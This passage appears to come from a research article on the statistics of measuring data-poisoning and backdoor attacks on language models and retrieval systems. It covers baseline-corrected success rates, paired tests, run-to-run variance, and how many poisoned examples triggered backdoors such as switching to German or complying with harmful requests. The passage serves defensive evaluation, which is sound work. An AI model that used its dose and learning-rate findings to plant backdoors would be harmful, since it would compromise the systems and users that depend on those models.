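In Dahal and Xiong's Mistral experiment, one poisoned passage per question raised the rate of the attacker's answer by 61 points on HotpotQA and by 67 on Natural Questions. Each dataset had 100 questions. If all samples are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference between these increases is roughly plus or minus 15 points. The interval for the difference between the raw attack success rates is plus or minus 12 points, so subtracting the baselines makes the comparison somewhat less precise. If the true difference between the increases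 were 6 points, a study would need about 1,200 questions per dataset to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

For the Abbott-corrected rate, w, the approximate standard error is

(1 - w) × √(p1/((1 - p1)n1) + p0/((1 - p0)n0)).

This follows from writing 1 - w as the ratio (1 - p1)/(1 - p0) and combining the relative errors of the numerator and denominator. w is 75% on HotpotQA and 71% on Natural Questions, and the interval for the gap is plus or minus 14 points.

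For a given Abbott-corrected rate w, the standard error grows with the baseline. The table gives the interval for a rate of 13% at four baselines, with 500 cases for each model.

| Baseline (p0) | Attack success rate (p1) | 95% interval for w |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.4% | 13% ± 4 points |
| 50% | 56.5% | 13% ± 12 points |
| 88.55% | 90.04% | 13% ± 31 points |
| 95% | 95.7% | 13% ± 49 points |

The third row uses the rates that *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* reports for BERT on hate speech posts rewritten as poetry. With an assumed 500 cases, the interval for w runs from -18% to 44%, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a substantial one. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 19,500 cases per model at this baseline, but only about 300 at a baseline of 5%.

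The formula fails when p1 is 100%, as on HotpotQA with five poisoned passages, but a one-sided limit still works. With 100 successes in 100 trials, the true p1 is probably at least 97%, so if p0 is 19%, w is at least about 96%.

### Paired results and related prompts

Both formulas treat the clean and poisoned results as separate samples, but researchers usually run both systems on the same cases. If a share g of the cases gains the behaviour and a share h loses it, the standard error of the difference is

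√((g + h - (g - h)²)/n).

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, 46 of 100 responses gained the attacker's answer and 3 lost it. The paired interval for the 43-point rise is plus or minus 10.8 points, and ignoring the pairing would widen it to plus or minus 12.1.

Pairing can improve precision much more at high baselines. In the hate speech example, if poisoning could add the attacker's label but never remove it, the paired interval for w would be plus or minus 9 points instead of 31. Two separately trained models probably disagree in both directions, so the real interval would lie between these two. Calculating it requires the number of inputs that gained the attacker's label and the number that lost it.

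McNemar's test uses the same information to check whether a change could be due to chance. It uses only the cases whose outcome differed between the two conditions and checks whether they split evenly between the two directions of change. Dahal and Xiong applied it to a simple defence, an instruction that warned the model about unreliable evidence. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, the attacker's answer disappeared from 7 responses and appeared in 19 others, which raised the count from 60 to 72. If the instruction had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 19 would occur 2.9% of the time, which matches the reported p value. An unpaired test would give about 7%, so a researcher using the usual 5% threshold would have missed the harm.

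Two tasks have different test cases, so a researcher can't pair results between them. They can instead compute a paired standard error within each task and combine the two. With Llama, the rate rose by 43 points on HotpotQA and 62 points on Natural Questions. The 19-point gap between these rises has an interval of about 5 to 33 points, so it is less likely to be due to chance than the 6-point gap with Mistral.

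These calculations also assume that the cases within a task are independent. Dahal and Xiong's questions share planted passages in groups of ten, so one badly written passage could affect several questions. They therefore used a group bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random with replacement, recalculates the result each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the effect of the defence TrustRAG on HotpotQA, the interval was -12 to 13 points. Treating the questions as independent gives plus or minus 12.4 points, so the grouping made little difference here. However, group bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with as few as ten groups.

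Repeated answers to one prompt are another source of dependence. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues estimated each attack success rate from 90 responses, three to each of 30 prompts. At a rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 10 points if all 90 responses are independent, but plus or minus 18 points if the three responses to each prompt always agree. They counted an attack as successful if its rate was at least 60%, which means that many attacks near that threshold could have been classified either way.

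Prompts that only reword one question, like the 50 variants that Draganov and colleagues used, have the same problem. If those variants carried only as much information as ten unrelated questions, the upper limit after 50 answers without a success would be 26% instead of 5.8%.

Rewording the test prompts can also change the success rate. *Localize-and-Detect* tested 108 poisoned models with prompts that reused the instructions from the training examples. Replacing those instructions with paraphrases lowered the median success rate from 59% to 47%. Adding more test prompts with the original instructions would not have revealed this drop. If the prompts for one task repeat the training instructions and those for another do not, part of the gap between the tasks will come from wording.

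### Variation between training runs

Two models trained on the same poisoned data can have different attack success rates, because training starts from random values or takes the examples in random order. Using more test prompts doesn't reduce this variation. Suppose the true rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around an average of 50%, and a researcher can score 1,500 independent outputs.

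| Models trained | Outputs per model | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 10.1 points |
| 3 | 500 | 5.9 points |
| 15 | 100 | 2.9 points |

The assumed standard deviation of 10 points between runs is modest. In the weight-editing attacks by Choudhary and colleagues, it was 24 to 29 points on traffic signs.

Published error bars do not always include variation between training runs. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues generated outputs three times from each trained model and computed standard errors from those repetitions, so the errors reflect randomness in the outputs but not in the training. Souly and colleagues repeated the training itself, using three random seeds for each of 24 pretraining set-ups (72 models) and five runs for each setting when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1. In their language-switching experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 training examples,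 they ran most doses twice, but did three runs for doses between 30 and 60 poisoned examples, where results varied more.

A comparison also needs several clean models, each trained separately. If a researcher compares ten poisoned models with one clean model, a chance error in the clean model's p0 shifts all ten differences in the same direction, and their agreement will look like strong evidence.

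### Choosing and matching tasks

Intervals and significance tests account only for random error, not for the validity problems that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. In a comparison across tasks, researchers have to address those problems mainly through their choice of tasks and targets.

One option is to use only target behaviours that a clean model almost never shows. Souly and colleagues did this partly out of necessity. Before safety training, a language model continues harmful text with more harmful text anyway, so they could not have measured a backdoor for harmful answers until they had finished pretraining and taught the model to refuse. They instead used a sudden switch from English to German, which is abnormal at every stage. It is also easy to score objectively, and they argue that the score depends little on how capable the model is.

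Choosing a target behaviour that unpoisoned models rarely show largely avoids the need to adjust for the baseline, but it excludes attacks on behaviours that models already show, such as writing insecure code. The researcher also has to check the baseline on the target task, where a word such as "birds" may already be common. In *Localize-and-Detect*, at most 3.3% of the original model's responses contained a word from the attacker's chosen category.

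A better control is to train the clean model on examples from the same task as the poisoned ones, but with their original responses, as Sun and colleagues did for some of the clean models in that study. Their poisoned examples came from a task, such as writing verse, that was absent from the ordinary training data, so training on them taught the model the task as well as the attacker's word. Training the clean model on the same task leaves the attacker's content as the main difference.

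If near-zero baselines are impractical, the researcher can look for tasks with equal baselines. At the same p0, all four measures increase with p1, so they all rank the tasks in the same order. The researcher can also match the number of possible outputs, because an attack that only makes the model guess at random would otherwise score higher on the task with fewer outputs. For example, a researcher might compare four-option history and chemistry questions on which clean models choose the attacker's option equally often.

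Matching on a measured baseline can select targets whose true baselines differ if the measurements are noisy. Suppose targets average 10% on one task and 40% on another, and the researcher picks targets from each that measured 20%. If half of the variance in measured rates within each task is due to chance, new samples will average about 15% for the first group and 30% for the second. Measuring p0 on samples that weren't used to choose the targets would reveal this difference. Even if the baselines are equal, the result applies only to the matched cases, which may be unusually hard questions in one task and unusually easy ones in the other.

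A crossed design gives every task the same set of targets and doses. *Localize-and-Detect* combined three tasks with four kinds of target (animals, places, names and years), three ways of expressing the target and three doses, and trained one Llama model for each of the 108 combinations. Attacks reached a 60% success rate in only 3 of the 36 models for the long narrative task, compared with 50 of the 72 models for verse and dialogue. An unlucky choice of target or dose can't easily explain the gap. However, the design does not equalise the tasks themselves, and the long narratives differ from the verse and dialogue in both length and kind.

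### Several targets per task

A single target can misrepresent a task, as the large differences between Tesla and Starbucks in *PoisonBench* suggest. If success rates vary between targets with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an estimate for the task that averages four targets has a standard error of 10 points, however many prompts the researcher uses. Using the same targets on both tasks helps because it lets the researcher compare the tasks target by target.

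The choice of summary statistic can also change how models rank. *PoisonForge* reports the average and highest success rates over 16 attack configurations for each model. Gemma-2-2B has a higher average than Qwen-3-4B (38.4% against 33.7%) but a lower maximum (72.9% against 84.9%). An attacker who can try many configurations in advance would care about the maximum, while someone estimating the risk from an unknown attacker might prefer the average.

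Maximum success rates are fair to compare only if each task had the same number of attempts. If the rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest of 16 will on average be 35 points above the mean, and the highest of four 21 points. A task tested with 16 targets would then look about 15 points more vulnerable than an identical task tested with four.

### The dose needed for a fixed effect

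A high dose can hide differences in susceptibility, so a researcher may prefer to fix the size of the effect and measure how much poison each task needs to reach it. Souly and colleagues varied the dose for three target behaviours.

| Target behaviour | How they measured success | Example of an effective dose |
|---|---|---|
| produce gibberish | rise in average perplexity when the trigger is present, with more than 50 counted as success | 250 documents during pretraining |
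| switch to German | share of triggered outputs that switch language | 50 to 90 examples when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| comply with harmful requests | share of triggered requests that the model answers, as judged by GPT-4o | 100 examples when fine-tuning Llama 3.1 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, so random tokens score very high. A rise in perplexity is not a share of cases and has no p0 in the sense used for the other two behaviours. For German, the stated dose is the number of examples at which success exceeded 80%. For harmful requests, the dose of 100 examples is based on a single model, which complied 96% of the time, and a smaller dose might also have worked.

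Almost everything besides the target behavior differs between the experiments, so the table is weak evidence that gibberish is harder to teach than German. The gibberish models learned from scratch, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was already trained. A gibberish document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, far more than 90 short questions and answers. In the harmful-request experiments, the training data also included one refusal without the trigger for every poisoned example, which may have helped the model learn when to respond to the trigger.

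Training settings can matter as much as the behaviour. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model. When Souly and colleagues raised it 16-fold for the German attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed to exceed 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The position of the poison also mattered. With all the poison at the end of fine-tuning and a constant learning rate, 100 or more poisoned examples worked very well on Llama 3.1, but fewer did not. By contrast, the German attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A comparison should therefore state the dose as a number of examples and tokens, not only as a percentage.

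Comparing how many poisoned examples each task needs to reach a fixed attack success rate also doesn't remove the baseline's influence. Suppose two tasks have baselines of 5% and 40%, and each poisoned example raises the log-odds by the same amount on both. To reach an attack success rate of 80%, the task with the lower baseline needs 2.4 times as many examples, even though the model is equally susceptible on both. If the poison instead acts as an independent added cause, that task needs 1.4 times as many. The researcher could set the target as a rise of 40 points or as an Abbott-corrected rate of 50%, but each choice assumes a particular account of how poison works.

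A good dose experiment includes a dose of zero, which gives p0 under the same training procedure, and several doses around the point where the rate climbs. Souly and colleagues tested every multiple of ten from 0 to 180 in their learning-rate experiment. That spacing locates the required dose only to within about ten examples, and variation between runs can shift the estimate further.

### A defence that scores well by raising the baseline

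An adjusted score can improve while the attack works exactly as often as before. Dahal and Xiong measure a defence's effect with a contrast, which is the rise caused by poisoning without the defence minus the rise with it. For TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage per question, the contrast is

(60 - 17) - (60 - 29) = 12 points,

and all 12 points come from the higher baseline.

Two other defences on the same questions show the problem more clearly. KeywordAgg has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the keywords from those answers. The prompt control is the warning about unreliable evidence.

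| Defence | Original database, before and after | Poisoned database, before and after | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 17 → 29 | 60 → 60 | +12 |
| KeywordAgg | 17 → 7 | 60 → 60 | -10 |
| Prompt control | 17 → 4 | 60 → 72 | -25 |

TrustRAG and KeywordAgg both left the poisoned count at 60. KeywordAgg also cut the attacker's answers on the original database by ten, yet its contrast is 22 points worse than TrustRAG's. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG again has the higher contrast (27 versus 23), although it left more of the attacker's answers on both the poisoned database (46 versus 42) and the original one (11 versus 3).

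Researchers cannot detect the problem from a confidence interval. The interval for TrustRAG's contrast on HotpotQA is 4 to 22 points, which excludes zero, so a researcher who looked only at the contrast could report a statistically significant benefit.

These counts come from string matching. When a language model judged whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer, TrustRAG reduced the number of endorsements on the poisoned HotpotQA database from 35 to 11, with about ten uncertain responses in each condition. The defence therefore probably helped, but the 12-point contrast is not evidence that it did.

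Comparing the rises on two tasks involves the same subtraction, so a researcher should report the rates behind each rise as well.

### A worked reporting table

The table below shows the Mistral comparison with one poisoned passage per question. The intervals for single rates use the Wilson method, which is standard and works better near 0% and 100% than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. All the intervals assume that the questions are independent, and those for the adjusted rates also do not account for the pairing.

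| Item | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (p1) | 80 of 100 (71% to 87%) | 72 of 100 (63% to 80%) | how often the poisoned system gives the attacker's answer |
| Unpoisoned baseline rate (p0) | 19 of 100 (13% to 28%) | 5 of 100 (2% to 11%) | how often the answer appears anyway |
| Difference from baseline | 61 points (50 to 72) | 67 points (57 to 77) | net responses per 100 that the poison changed |
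| Abbott-corrected rate | 75% (65% to 85%) | 71% (61% to 80%) | net rise as a share of the room above the baseline |
| Baseline type | same model, original database | same | that the poison caused the difference |
| Success criterion | response contains the attacker's answer | same | claims about mentions, not endorsements |
| Output options | free text | free text | that random guessing adds little to either rate |
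| Dose | one planted passage per question | same | a comparison at this dose only |
| Training runs | none, since the attack changes only the database | same | no claim about newly trained models |

For an attack on training data, the last row would give the number of poisoned and clean models and the range of rates among them. The dose row would add the number of poisoned tokens, the total amount of training data and the learning rate. For a classifier, the row on output options would give the number of labels and the share of test cases whose correct label is the target.

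Together, these entries support the claim that the attack greatly increased mentions of the attacker's answer on both datasets, but not a ranking, because the gaps between the adjusted rates are smaller than their margins of error. If each dataset had a different judge, even the claim about equal scoring would need evidence on each judge's errors.

The researcher should also keep the full outputs and release the result for each case, so that others can count gains and losses or apply another criterion. For example, an early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final responses. On HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared in 23 of 100 saved lines with one poisoned passage and 26 with five. The raw logs still contained the complete responses, and rescoring them raised the counts to 60 and 91.
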